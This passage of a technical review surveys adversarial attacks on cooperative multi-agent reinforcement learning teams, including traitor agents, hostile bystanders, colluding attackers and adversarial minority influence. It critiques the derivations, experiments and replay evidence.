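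The remaining tests used QMIX and varied the number of traitors in both team sizes. The team's win rate fell with each added traitor. CuDA2's advantage over plain reversal was small with one traitor and became clearer with two or three. The reason may be that the reversed reward gets harder to learn from as more traitors share it. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that the traitors' collisions break up the formation and leave the marines in situations they never trained for. Both explanations could be true, and the curves do not distinguish between them.

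Two or three traitors did more damage to the team of six than to the team of eight. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the higher ratio of traitors to loyal marines. The pattern did not hold with one traitor, but that may only reflect variation across the five runs.

They also plotted deaths on the team's side, but the win rate is the better measure here because the death count includes the traitors themselves. A traitor that flees and survives lowers the count, even if its absence from the fighting helped the enemy.

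Chen and colleagues tested the shaping on its own by giving two traitors in the eight-marine battle the raw RND error as a bonus, without turning it into a potential. They compared the two versions using maps of where the units went. The loyal marines moved over a smaller area with the raw bonus, which the researchers interpret as a weaker effect on the marines' behaviour. They gave no win rates for this comparison, so it is unclear how much of CuDA2's damage depends on the potential-based form and how much would come from any curiosity bonus.

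### Bystanders with a different reward

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much extra units can harm a team. The added units belonged to neither side and could not harm the team directly. The teams had trained with such units moving at random, so the presence of extra units was not new.

Hostile bystanders cut the team's win rate on 8m from 95% to 8%. On MMM, where each side has a Medivac, two Marauders and seven Marines, it fell from 96% to 0%. In a driving simulator, three hostile cars cut the success rate of three trained cars on a motorway from 100% to 12%, and that of a single car at an intersection from 72% to 28%.

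Peng and colleagues also doubted the reversed reward, because an outsider may not know the team's reward and because nearly all the feedback early in training is negative, which they say makes it hard for the policy to converge. Their attackers instead receive one large reward at the end if the team fails. A network with a memory of earlier observations learns to split this reward into estimates for individual steps that add up to the final outcome. Unlike potential-based shaping, this split is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, because errors in the estimates can favour the wrong actions.

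In practice it worked much better than the conventional reward on the easier tasks. It lowered the win rate by about 80 points on both 8m and MMM, while the conventional reward lowered it by about 20 and 15 points respectively. With two attackers on 8m, training took 2 million episodes instead of 18 million. On 6h_vs_8z, a hard battle of six Hydralisks against eight Zealots, both rewards lowered the win rate by about 90 points. Defeating a team that is already close to losing seems to take little skill, so the choice of reward matters most when the team would otherwise win comfortably.

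The number of attackers mattered here too. With one to three bystanders on each of these three StarCraft maps, more attackers generally did more damage.

### Attackers that share what they see

CuDA2's traitors share a reward, but each acts on its own. Niu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CAMA*, studied attackers that also exchange information during the battle. They defined three forms of collusion:

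- **Collective:** the attackers pool their observations, and all of them attack at every step.
- **Disguised:** they pool their observations but attack only when they expect it to be worthwhile, and otherwise behave like normal members.
- **Spied:** some attackers behave normally and pass on what they see, while others attack. These roles can change during the battle.

In the collective form, a transformer network combines the attackers' observations into a shared summary, and each attacker chooses its action from this summary and its own view. Niu and colleagues prove that sharing can't reduce the damage done by the best possible attackers, because an attacker can always ignore the extra information and act as it would have alone. The proof doesn't show how much sharing helps, and a trained attacker could still do worse because it has more input to interpret.

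If the attackers could freely share everything they have seen, one planner could in principle choose all their actions. Their Dec-POMDP would then become a single-agent POMDP again, though with many more possible actions.

Niu and colleagues tested two, three and four attackers against frozen MAPPO teams on four StarCraft maps, with five random seeds. They built their collective attack on adversarial minority influence, an existing method designed for a single attacker. For comparison, they ran that method and four other single-attacker methods with several attackers at once, each attacker using only its own observations. The table gives the attackers' reward, which is higher when the team does worse. In each cell, the first number is for the best of the five uncoordinated methods and the second is for the collective attack.

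| Battle | Two attackers | Three attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z | 16.39 / 17.31 | 18.28 / 18.70 | 18.24 / 19.41 |
| 1c3s5z | 16.02 / 17.05 | 17.43 / 18.17 | 18.59 / 18.87 |
| 8m | 13.29 / 13.68 | 15.49 / 15.58 | 16.86 / 17.07 |
| MMM | 15.51 / 15.66 | 17.75 / 18.01 | 19.14 / 19.16 |

Sharing observations helped in every case, but only by 0.1% to 6.4%. The gains were largest on the two maps with Colossi, Stalkers and Zealots. Adding another attacker usually helped more. On all four maps, three uncoordinated attackers earned more than two that shared their observations.

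Adding more attackers does not always strengthen an attack if they don't coordinate. On 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z, the reward of uncoordinated minority-influence attackers fell from 18.28 with three to 17.64 with four. Niu and colleagues suggest that the attackers interfered with each other, but the standard deviation with four was 0.56, so the drop could be partly chance. In a separate test on that map, attackers that averaged their observations did better than attackers that shared nothing, and the transformer did better than both.

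Niu and colleagues report no results for one attacker, so none of these experiments measures what a second attacker adds. Their attackers also replace members of the team instead of joining it. With four attackers on 8m, only four loyal marines remain to fight eight enemies, so part of the rising reward must come from the shrinking team. A test with the extra attackers standing idle would show how large that part is. CuDA2's curves are better evidence that the number of attackers matters in itself, since all the trained marines stay on the team however many traitors join.

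Attackers that hold back are somewhat less effective. With two attackers on 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z, the disguised form earned 17.11 and the spied form 16.96, compared with 17.31 for the collective form. The drop was sometimes larger. On 8m with three attackers, the spied form earned 13.95, less than the 15.49 earned by uncoordinated attackers. Battles also lasted longer, averaging 127 steps under the spied form with two attackers on MMM, compared with 55 under constant attack.

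## Adversarial minority influence: steering the other members towards a chosen failure

CuDA2 rewards a traitor for pushing the team into any unfamiliar formation, whether or not that formation makes the team lose. Adversarial minority influence (AMI), which produced several of the results above, instead rewards the controlled member when the others become likely to take particular actions that a second learning agent has chosen for them. Li and colleagues first posted the method in 2023, revised it in 2024, and published a journal version in *Neural Networks* in November 2025.

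The name comes from social psychology, where minority influence means that a small, determined group changes the views of a majority. Li and colleagues wanted to solve two problems that earlier attacks on two-player games had not faced:

- **The influence problem.** All the members of a team react to each other. If the attacker disturbs one of them, the others change their behaviour too, which makes it hard to work out which of the attacker's actions changed the team most.
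- **The cooperation problem.** Members that act strangely do not necessarily fail together. A marine that shoots at the second-best enemy still helps its team. The attacker has to find a combination of mistakes that adds up to a defeat, possibly many steps later.

AMI has one component for each problem. An influence measure estimates how the controlled member affects each of the others, and a program called the targeted adversarial oracle selects the actions to steer them towards.

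### Splitting mutual information in two

The starting point is mutual information, which researchers often use to measure how strongly cooperating agents affect each other. It builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

The entropy is 0 bits if the outcome b is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. Let aₖ be the attacker's action now, bᵢ the action of another member i at the next step, and c the present state together with the other members' present actions. The mutual information between aₖ and bᵢ is then

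I(aₖ; bᵢ | c) = H(bᵢ | c) − H(bᵢ | c, aₖ)

The first term, the marginal entropy, is the uncertainty about the member's next action when the attacker's action is unknown. The second, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty that remains once the attacker's action is known. If the attacker's action has no effect on the member's next action, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

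Li and colleagues call the first term minority influence and the second, which is subtracted, majority influence. They keep only the first. They argue that the other members' policies are frozen and hard to shift, while the attacker can easily change its own. An attacker trained to maximise mutual information might therefore learn to choose actions that predict what the others were going to do anyway, which would raise the mutual information without harming the team.

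They give the example of a member that goes left 20% of the time and right 80% of the time, whatever happens. An attacker that copies the member's choice raises the mutual information between their actions from 0 to 0.72 bits without affecting the member's behaviour.

However, the example leaves out the order of events. The attacker can copy the member only because the member has already chosen. In the real attack, the attacker moves first, and in these experiments its network has no memory of earlier steps. If a member ignores the attacker, the attacker's action therefore adds no information about that member beyond what the state already reveals, so the mutual information would be zero if the predictions were accurate.

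There may be a better reason to drop the conditional term. Maximising mutual information means minimising that term, which rewards the attacker when the other agents' next actions are easy to predict. A well-trained team is probably most predictable in the situations it knows best, which an attacker should avoid.

### Influence and indecision

A small example shows the drawback of removing the term. Suppose a member either advances or retreats, and the attacker chooses equally often between two moves, X and Y. The member advances with probability 0.9 after X and 0.1 after Y. Overall, it advances with probability 0.5, so the marginal entropy of its action is 1 bit. Once the attacker's move is known, the remaining entropy is that of a 90:10 choice, or 0.469 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.531 bits.

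Now suppose the member advances with probability 1/2 after either move. The marginal entropy is still 1 bit, but the conditional entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero.

| Situation | Marginal entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive member, attacker alternates between X and Y at random | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Undecided member, attacker alternates between X and Y at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
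| Responsive member, attacker always plays X | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

The attacker strongly affects the responsive member and has no effect on the undecided one, yet both have the same marginal entropy. On its own, the term that Li and colleagues keep measures how unpredictable a member is, whatever the cause. In their own example, too, it stays at 0.72 bits even though the attacker has no influence. Within a single situation, the attacker can't raise this value by changing its own policy, which Li and colleagues see as an advantage. Over a whole battle, however, an attacker could still earn a high score by seeking out situations in which the others are undecided anyway.

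The last row shows a weakness in both measures. A trained attacker often settles on one move in each situation. If it always plays X, the member advances nine times out of ten, which may be what the attacker needs. Yet the marginal entropy falls by more than half and the mutual information falls to zero.

### Replacing the uniform target

The next step of the derivation deals with part of this difficulty. Let p be the probabilities of the member's next action, averaged over the attacker's possible moves, and let U be the uniform distribution, which gives each of K actions a probability of 1/K. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is here

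D(p ‖ U) = Σ p(b) log₂ (K · p(b)) = log₂ K − H(p)

Rearranging gives H(p) = log₂ K − D(p ‖ U). Since log₂ K is constant, raising the marginal entropy is the same as bringing the member closer to choosing uniformly at random. Li and colleagues generalise this by replacing the uniform distribution with any distribution the attacker prefers, and the divergence with any measure of distance. In the final method, the preferred distribution puts all its probability on a single target action.

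If the target in the example is "advance", the attacker's score can be the probability that the member advances. Always playing X then scores 0.9 and alternating between X and Y scores 0.5, so the policy that controls the member now scores higher.

The undecided member also scores 0.5, though, and a member that was going to advance anyway would score close to 1. Isolating the attacker's effect would require subtracting the probability that the member would have taken the target action if its teammate had behaved normally. AMI does not do this, so its influence score combines what the attacker caused with what the others were already inclined to do. This matters less if the targets are in fact harmful, because situations where members already lean towards harmful actions are also bad for the team.

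### Why several distance measures agree

For discrete actions such as those in StarCraft, AMI uses the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two distributions. Let p\* be the predicted probability of the target action. The target distribution gives 1 to that action and 0 to every other, so the distance is

(1 − p\*) + (sum of the probabilities of all other actions) = (1 − p\*) + (1 − p\*) = 2(1 − p\*)

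For example, if the predicted probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first action is the target, the distance is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. The distance is the same however the remaining 0.4 is divided between the other two actions. The L1 distance therefore ranks a member's possible policies in the reverse order of the target action's probability, and AMI corrects for this by putting a minus sign in front of the distance.

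Li and colleagues compared five measures for discrete actions and found that the attack worked about equally well with all of them, which they take as a sign that it is stable. Some of that agreement follows from the algebra, because every measure except Euclidean distance ranks a single member's policies in the same order. These measures include the target's probability, p\*, its logarithm, and the largest single difference between the two distributions, which always equals 1 − p\* because no other action can have more than the remaining probability. The logarithm does, however, weight members differently when the algorithm adds up their scores. Euclidean distance can produce a different ranking only when there are more than two actions.

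The equivalent measures still differ by a constant, which can affect training when episodes vary in length. With the negative L1 distance, the attacker receives between −2 and 0 points per member at each step, so it loses fewer points in a short battle. With the plain probability, it receives between 0 and 1, so it gains more points in a long battle. This difference may partly explain why the L1 version did best in the StarCraft test.

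For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, AMI uses the probability density of the target action under a predicted normal distribution.

### Predicting what the others will do

The attacker cannot read the other members' networks, so AMI trains a separate network to predict their actions. This network takes the full state and everyone's current actions and outputs probabilities for each member's next action. It learns from recorded episodes to give higher probabilities to the actions the members took next.

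The prediction network can also estimate how a member would have responded to a move the attacker did not make. AMI needs these estimates because p is an average over all the attacker's possible moves, each weighted by its probability under the attacker's current policy.

Taken literally, this averaging means that if the attacker alternates between X and Y and the target is "advance", the average probability is 0.5 whichever move the attacker makes in a given step. Both moves then earn the same influence reward for that step, unless the target itself depends on the move. The attacker can learn that X is better only from later steps, if X has put the team into a state where advancing stays likely. AMI should therefore be better at teaching the attacker to have lasting effects on its teammates than momentary ones.

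### The targeted adversarial oracle

The targeted adversarial oracle is a second reinforcement learning agent used only during training. At each step, it sees the state and everyone's actions and chooses a target action for each of the other members to take next. It learns with PPO, and its reward is the harm done to the team over the whole episode, so it can choose target actions that look harmless at first but lead to a defeat later.

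Li and colleagues expect the oracle to adapt to how much power the attacker has. It can choose riskier actions for the other members if they are easy to sway, but should look for small changes that the attacker can achieve if they are hard to sway.

Li and colleagues give an example from the 10m_vs_11m battle, where the target actions made some marines arrive late and scattered the team's fire. The oracle chose nearly fixed target actions for two marines with high influence scores and more varied ones for a third with a low score. Li and colleagues conclude that the oracle steers susceptible members towards a specific mistake and only tries to keep the others from playing well. The example is weak evidence for this, because a marine that often takes its target action gets a high influence score whether or not the attacker caused the action.

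The description of the oracle's training also does not explain how the oracle could learn to choose better targets. No agent carries out the targets, because the other members follow their frozen policies and the attacker acts on its own observation, which does not include the targets. The harm to the team within an episode therefore does not depend on which targets the oracle draws, and PPO has only chance correlations to learn from. A target can make a difference later by changing the attacker's reward and so its next policy update, but the training rule as described gives the oracle no credit for that. The released code may handle this differently. For now, the best evidence that the oracle helps comes from experiments that remove it.

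### The combined reward and the training loop

The controlled member maximises the sum of two rewards:

r = r_adv + λ · (I₁ + I₂ + …)

Here r_adv is the adversary reward, which measures harm to the team, and Iᵢ is the influence score for member i. The constant λ sets the weight given to influence. If λ is 0, only the adversary reward remains, and AMI becomes the direct method that Gleave and colleagues used, applied to a cooperative team.

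In StarCraft, the adversary's reward counts losses among both allies and enemies, as in MARLSafe. In Multi-Agent MuJoCo, it is the negative of the reward for moving forward. The trained team's reward also includes a small penalty for large movements, which Li and colleagues leave out of the adversary's reward because it is unrelated to the attacker's goal.

Training repeats five steps:

1. The attacker plays a batch of episodes with the frozen team, and the oracle draws a target for each member at every step.
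2. The prediction network trains on the actions that the members took.
3. The oracle updates its policy using the adversary reward.
4. The algorithm calculates the influence scores and adds them to the adversary reward.
5. The attacker updates its policy with PPO, using the combined reward.

After training, the attacker discards the oracle and the prediction network and keeps only its own policy.

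### Ten robots told to gather

Li and colleagues tested AMI on ten e-puck2s, small two-wheeled robots often used in research and teaching. The robots' task was to gather at any one point in a two-by-two-metre arena. A motion-capture system tracked them and gave each robot its distance and angle to all the others. The team's reward was the negative sum of the distances between all pairs of robots, minus a small penalty for large wheel movements.

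The researchers trained the team and the attackers in simulation, then froze the learned policies and loaded them onto the robots. They compared AMI with the method of Gleave and colleagues and with two methods from papers on two-player games. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) targets the part of the victim's observation to which the victim's network is most sensitive. *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-Player Competitive Games* (2021) raises the attacker's reward and lowers the victim's at the same time.

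Each of the four methods had ten trials on the real robots. In each round, the robots started from the same positions for every method, which allowed a paired comparison.

| Attack | Mean adversary reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues' method | 47.59 | 4.53 |
| Sensitivity-based method | 47.56 | 4.21 |
| Method with two rewards | 47.81 | 5.07 |
| AMI | 53.24 | 2.81 |

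AMI scored 5.43 points above the best of the other methods, a gain of about 11%. Its advantage over each of them was statistically significant (p < 0.05 against the method with two rewards and p < 0.001 against the other two). The test accounts for variation in the starting positions but not for variation between training runs, unless the researchers used a different attacker in each trial.

The robots' paths suggest where the difference came from. Under every method, the attacker moved away while the others gathered, but one of the gathered robots then went to join the attacker only under AMI.

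This greatly affects the team's reward. If nine robots stand together and the attacker stays away, nine pairs of robots are far apart. If one robot joins the attacker, the groups of two and eight make 16 distant pairs. If all these pairs were equally far apart, the attacker's reward per step would rise by more than three quarters. The measured gain was much smaller, probably because the robot left only late in a trial, and perhaps not in every trial.

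In a gathering task, driving towards a distant teammate is normally the right thing to do, and the robot that left could not know that this teammate would never come back. Its move harmed the team because the other eight stayed where they were.

The task also suits the attacker because every robot always receives the attacker's distance and angle, so the attacker can affect all its teammates at any time. In StarCraft, the limited sight range prevents this.

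### Twelve simulated tasks

Li and colleagues ran simulated tests on six StarCraft battles and six Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, all with teams trained by MAPPO, and trained each attack with five random seeds. AMI performed best in 10 of the 12 tasks. Four equally good methods would each be expected to win about three, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Most of the results are learning curves, however, and the size of the advantage varies. On 3m, a battle of three marines against three, the comparison methods all reached the same score, which suggests that a better method adds little against an easy target.

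In the StarCraft battles, Li and colleagues added a unit to the team, trained the enlarged team together and then took over the extra unit. Adding the unit compensates for the lost firepower, but the caveat about MARLSafe's 11m map also applies here.

Two results come with exact figures, one from 3s5z_vs_3s6z and the other from HalfCheetah 6x1, in which six agents each control one joint of a simulated running robot.

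| Attack on the ordinary team | 3s5z_vs_3s6z: adversary reward | HalfCheetah 6x1: team's reward for forward motion |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.40 | 2,310 |
| AMI controls the first agent | 9.01 | 73 |
| AMI controls the second agent | 10.37 | 352 |

When AMI controlled the first joint, the robot lost 97% of its reward for forward motion. It would probably have lost part of that reward even if the joint had just stopped working.

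A third task, swimming, gives better evidence that AMI does more than withhold help. The team controls a chain of segments that should move in one direction as fast as possible. Attackers trained with the other three methods only refused to cooperate, and the remaining segments still moved the body forward. The AMI attacker instead got the others to turn the body clockwise. The uncooperative attackers serve as a rough control because they show what the team can do without one member's help.

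All four attacks failed on Ant 4x2, a task with a four-legged robot, although AMI worked well on Swimmer 4x2, where the attacker controls the same number of joints. The share of the body that an attacker controls therefore does not determine how much harm it can do. Li and colleagues suggest that the ant's movement may be stable whatever one agent does, that the controlled agent may be unimportant, or that the other agents may respond little to it. If the last explanation is right, AMI has limited effect on this task because it relies on influencing the other agents.

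### What each component adds

Li and colleagues tested two ablated versions of AMI on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and HalfCheetah 6x1. The first restored the conditional entropy term, which made the influence measure two-way again. The second kept only the marginal entropy and so had no targets. Both did less damage than the complete method.

On HalfCheetah, the two-way version did worse than an attacker with no influence reward. In a separate test, an attacker with ordinary mutual information as its bonus also often did worse than one with no bonus, and its results worsened as the bonus's weight increased. These results support dropping the conditional term, but they do not show why it is harmful. The attacker may be adapting to its teammates, or the term may be rewarding it for keeping the team in familiar, predictable situations. The results fit both explanations equally well.

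Comparing the attack with and without targets shows that having targets helps, but not necessarily that the oracle chooses them well. A constant push towards almost any single action could also disrupt a team whose members need to do different things at different times. Testing the attack with arbitrary fixed targets would show how much the choice of target contributes.

Li and colleagues also tested λ at 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The best value was 0.1 in the StarCraft battle and 1 on HalfCheetah, and larger values reduced the damage. They offer two explanations. First, a large bonus can make it harder for the attacker's critic to learn stable estimates, and it magnifies the prediction network's errors. Second, it may make the attacker focus too much on the next step, because the influence score measures effects only one step ahead.

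The best value of λ differs between tasks, so an attacker has to tune it. The published settings list three values of λ for the StarCraft battles and four for the MuJoCo tasks, but only one value for each parameter specific to the other methods. Li and colleagues state that they tuned every method for its best performance, but choosing among several versions of AMI with only five seeds each could still slightly exaggerate its lead.

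Li and colleagues also compared three adversary rewards. Their own gave the best results overall, ahead of a reversal of the team's reward and a reward that also included the victims' losses. In the StarCraft comparison, they measured success by the same two-sided reward that their attacker had trained on, which gave it an advantage. The team's win rate or original reward would be more neutral. They sensibly avoid the win rate because several attacks can reduce it to zero, and it then no longer shows which of them does the most damage.

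### How far the results extend

Most of the evidence comes from MAPPO teams in which the attacker controls the first agent, but AMI also beat the other methods against QMIX teams on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z. Li and colleagues also put the attacker in each of the nine positions in turn on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and AMI was best in eight. They ran no comparable check for the other battles or the robots. A real attacker may be able to choose which member to control, and the most damaging choice could differ from one team to another.

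The other three methods were designed for one attacker and one victim, and Li and colleagues adapted them by treating the rest of the team as several victims. Two of the comparisons are therefore less informative, since a method designed for teams might have done better. The comparison with Gleave and colleagues' method is more useful because it used the same code, networks and adversary reward, which isolates the effect of the influence bonus.

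Other groups have since used AMI, mostly as a component or a point of comparison. Chen and colleagues measured win rates under AMI, but these do not separate the effect of the influence bonus from that of ordinary control. In Niu and colleagues' tests on 1c3s6z_vs_1c3s5z, AMI was the best of the five uncoordinated methods with three attackers, but not with four. This shows that AMI's lead depends on the setting, though it does not directly test the original claim, because AMI was designed for one attacker.

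A team can fail when its members influence each other too little. Lee and colleagues, whose attacks hide members from each other, also use mutual information, but their attacker tries to minimise the influence between groups of agents. They use this attacker to train more robust teams. The amount of influence alone does not show whether members are following a hostile teammate or have stopped responding to each other, which is another reason to specify a target.

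The other members may also respond in ways that limit the damage. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies teams that must keep the cost of unsafe behaviour below a limit. It shows that when a team is at that limit, the unaffected agents can generally offset a small increase in the cost by adjusting their own actions, provided those actions affect the cost. The paper's attack therefore looks for actions that stay harmful even if the unaffected agents respond as well as they can within a set range. AMI instead learns from how one frozen team actually responds. That should make it more effective against that team, but perhaps less effective against a team that responds differently.

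This dependence on one team is also AMI's main practical limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training takes millions of interactions with that team, and they propose training against substitute policies instead. One of their results gives this idea some support. They trained an attacker against a version of the team retrained to resist AMI, then tested it on the original team. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, it earned an adversary reward of 8.00, compared with 9.01 for the attacker trained on the original team. On HalfCheetah, it cut the forward reward from 2,310 to 620, a loss of 73%, compared with 97% for the attacker trained on the original team. However, the two versions of the team were closely related, and an outsider training a substitute from scratch would probably get a poorer match.

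In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) criticise most existing attacks for assuming access to the team's weights or the ability to train substitute policies. They tested attackers in 22 environments and found that they could still be effective when they could only see the agents' observations, or had no access at all. But these attackers disturb what the agents perceive and do not control a team member, so it remains unclear how well an AMI attacker would do with so little access.

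## Which behaviours of the controlled member do the damage

Because a fall in win rate does not show what the attacker did to cause it, researchers watch replays, and five of the papers discussed so far describe what they saw. The behaviours fall into three groups: the controlled member withholds its own help, leads the others into bad decisions, or physically gets in their way. None of the five papers gives counts of these behaviours.

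### Withdrawing from the fight

Two of the papers report attackers that hide. Lin and colleagues saw this in attackers that always took the lowest-valued action and in attackers that had learned a policy. The first kind walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed there even after its team had lost, so the controlled Stalker was still alive when the episode ended. The learned attacker also left its team at once, but came out of hiding when the others were almost beaten. It walked towards the enemy, usually backed away once within sight, and died.

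Guo and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence. Their traitor stays behind the team while the others attack normally. After they have all died, it walks forward and quickly dies too. The attacker in the minority-influence replay also approaches the enemy last.

MARLSafe's death counts support this ending. On 2s3z, the QMIX team lost an average of 4.97 of its five units per episode over 32 episodes, or 159 of 160 units in total, so the traitor survived at most once. The MAPPO teams lost every unit in every episode on both maps. The counts don't show whether the traitor hid before it died.

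The final walk comes too late to do much damage. In MARLSafe, the traitor probably makes this walk because it earns points when allies die and when the team loses. A traitor that stayed in hiding would leave the battle undecided until time ran out. Lin and colleagues rewarded their attacker only for a low team score and do not explain why it behaved the same way.

In Chen and colleagues' battle experiments with CuDA2, traitors trained with a plain reversed reward ran away, while those trained with CuDA2 disturbed the marines before leaving the combat area. Traitors can also withdraw by accident. One that acted at random wandered to the edge of the map, where the enemies did not find it.

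Hiding is the hostile behaviour most similar to the unit being absent. The team loses the unit's firepower, and its teammates absorb all the enemy's fire. But the unit has little chance to mislead them, because once it is out of their sight, it can affect their choices only through what they remember of it.

### Leading teammates out of position

Lin and colleagues mention that their learned attacker lured some of its teammates "at times", but give no further detail. The Byzantine paper by Li and colleagues has a clearer example, from the battle of four marines against three. The teams were trained with MADDPG or with M3DDPG, a variant that prepares agents for small harmful changes to each other's actions. The hostile marine moved down the map and two of the three loyal marines left the battle with it, so the third had to face all three enemies alone.

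In a second replay from that paper, the hostile marine advanced as if to join the fight, and two marines at half health retreated. This move, called kiting, is normally sensible because the enemy has to chase the unit that steps out of range instead of shooting it. Here it exposed another marine with little health left, which died immediately.

Li and colleagues interpret the retreat as a response to the false sign that help was coming, but the replay shows only that the two marines retreated while the hostile one advanced. Researchers could test this interpretation by restarting the battle from the same moment with the hostile marine standing still. If the two marines retreated anyway, the advance did not cause their retreat.

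The robot that left its group to join the attacker in the gathering experiment is a physical example of the same behaviour. Li and colleagues photographed the final positions but do not report in how many of the ten trials a robot left.

A malfunctioning team member can also disturb its neighbours. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies team members that break down and then stand still or act at random. In one replay of marines fighting Zealots, when one marine starts acting at random, a marine near it also stops acting sensibly. A disturbed neighbour therefore doesn't by itself show that an attacker has learned to mislead.

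### Splitting the group and scattering its fire

In the minority-influence replay of 10m_vs_11m, the attacker draws some marines back, which splits the team into two groups. One group meets the enemy while the other is still on its way. The first group dies, and the enemies then concentrate their fire on the second.

Frederick Lanchester's square law, a combat model from the First World War, shows why arriving in parts is so costly. It assumes that each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies still firing. If A marines fight B enemies and each marine is q times as effective as an enemy, then

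qA² − B²

stays constant throughout the battle. Suppose ten marines face eleven enemies and q is 2. If they arrive together, the constant is 2 × 100 − 121 = 79. The marines win, with √(79/2), or about six, still alive.

If the same ten marines arrive in two groups of five, they lose, although none of them shoots any worse. The first group can contribute only 2 × 25 = 50, which leaves √(121 − 50), or about 8.4, enemies. The second group contributes another 50, which leaves √(71 − 50), or about 4.6.

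In the same replay, the marines also fired at many different enemies instead of killing them one at a time. Suppose two marines face two enemies, each unit fires one shot per round and never misses, and each enemy dies after four hits. If both marines shoot at the same enemy, it dies after two rounds and the other after four, so the enemies fire six shots. If each marine picks a different target, both enemies survive until the fourth round and fire eight shots, a third more, even though the marines deal the same damage.

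The StarCraft reward counts damage as well as kills, so MARLSafe's scores allow a rough estimate of how much the teams scattered their fire. A marine has 45 health points, so the eleven enemies on 11m have 495. Adding 110 points for kills and 200 for victory gives a total of 805, which the benchmark scales to 20. The average reward of the QMIX teams with a traitor implies that the surviving enemies had lost about 121 health points between them, so on average at least 2.7 enemies per battle survived wounded. For the MAPPO teams, the loss was about 77 points, or at least 1.7 wounded survivors. Perfectly focused fire would leave at most one. There is no matching figure for an unattacked team that lost, so it is unknown how much of the scattering the traitor caused.

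Trained teams also make such mistakes without any attacker. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for starting positions from which unattacked teams fail. They define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than by one agent's inability to act well on its own, and point out that a low reward does not show which of the two occurred.

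The replays are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the Byzantine paper, marines trained with MAPPO neither focused their fire nor kited properly under attack, which Li and colleagues attribute to the team never having learned the skills. Another team in that paper spread its fire over two enemies. It is hard to know whether the hostile marine caused either failure without a replay of the same team starting from the same position with no attacker.

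### Collisions and hovering at the edge of sight

CuDA2's traitors bumped into the marines early in each episode, then moved back and forth at the edge of the marines' sight range. Chen and colleagues, the only group to report these behaviours, believe that both disrupted the marines' decisions.

A plausible explanation for the damage from hovering is that the traitor repeatedly crosses the edge of the marines' sight range, so it keeps appearing in and disappearing from their observations. In ordinary battles, a teammate that disappears has often died and does not return. A teammate that vanishes and reappears every few steps is probably rare in training, so the marines' networks may respond badly to it.

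The evidence consists of screenshots and maps of where the units spent their time. The maps show that the traitors left the centre and that the marines spread out, but they do not record collisions or crossings of the sight boundary. Chen and colleagues also did not test hovering and collisions separately. Switching off collisions would isolate the effect of hovering, and hiding the traitors from the marines' observations would isolate the effect of collisions.

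### Blocking and wasting shared resources

There is little evidence on blocking. In level-based foraging, a hostile agent could stand in the others' way or collide with them on purpose and cause a permanent deadlock. Li and colleagues mention both in the Byzantine paper but turned collisions off to study attacks without physical interference. Their foraging results therefore cover only other harms, such as refusing to help collect an item. None of the five replay papers used Overcooked, a cooking game whose narrow kitchens would make blocking easy.

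The best measurements of wasted resources come from a study of selfish agents, not saboteurs. In *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026), six agents share one unit of a resource at each of 100 steps. Each agent either claims the unit or yields. A single claimer gets all of it. If several agents claim it, a fraction c is lost and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

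One method trained the agents to maximise a welfare measure that gives extra weight to the worst-off. These agents learned to yield, and a lone free-rider took everything, six times its fair share. The free-rider made the distribution unfair but did not reduce the total, so a team whose shared reward counted only the total would have lost nothing.

A hostile member could reduce the total by claiming whenever someone else does. Suppose the other members take turns, so that exactly one of them claims at each step. If the hostile member always claims, it causes a clash every time, leaving only 1 − c of the resource. With c at 0.9, the team loses 90% of it. If the others respond by yielding, the waste stops, but the hostile member gets everything.

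Savcı's free-riders sought their own gain and did not aim to cause waste. Teams trained with Savcı's method, which teaches agents to contest only when necessary, still delivered 83% to 96% of the resource against a trained free-rider. Teams trained with another fairness method, SOTO, always contested. With c at 0.9, they delivered only 10%, even without a free-rider. A team's own response can therefore waste more than a selfish member does, and a saboteur might try to provoke that response.

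### What researchers counted and what they only saw

| Behaviour | Who reported it | Evidence beyond a description |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, then dying last | Lin and colleagues; Guo and colleagues | Death counts confirm the ending in MARLSafe |
| Leaving the combat area | Chen and colleagues | Maps of positions in one type of battle |
| Luring teammates away | Lin and colleagues; Li and colleagues on minority influence; Li and colleagues on Byzantine members | Photographs of the robots' final positions |
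| Splitting the group | Li and colleagues on minority influence | None |
| Scattering the team's fire | Li and colleagues on minority influence; Li and colleagues on Byzantine members | A record of some marines' actions |
| Colliding and hovering | Chen and colleagues | Maps of positions, without counts of either behaviour |
| Wasting a shared resource | Savcı | Measured over five training runs, but without a saboteur |

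Researchers usually pick replays because they illustrate a point, so the behaviour in a striking replay may be typical or rare. Measuring how often it occurs would not be difficult, since the simulator tracks every position and action. For each battle, a program could record how long the attacker was out of sight, how far apart in time the marines reached the enemy, and how many targets they shot at in each step.

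### The ladder of baselines

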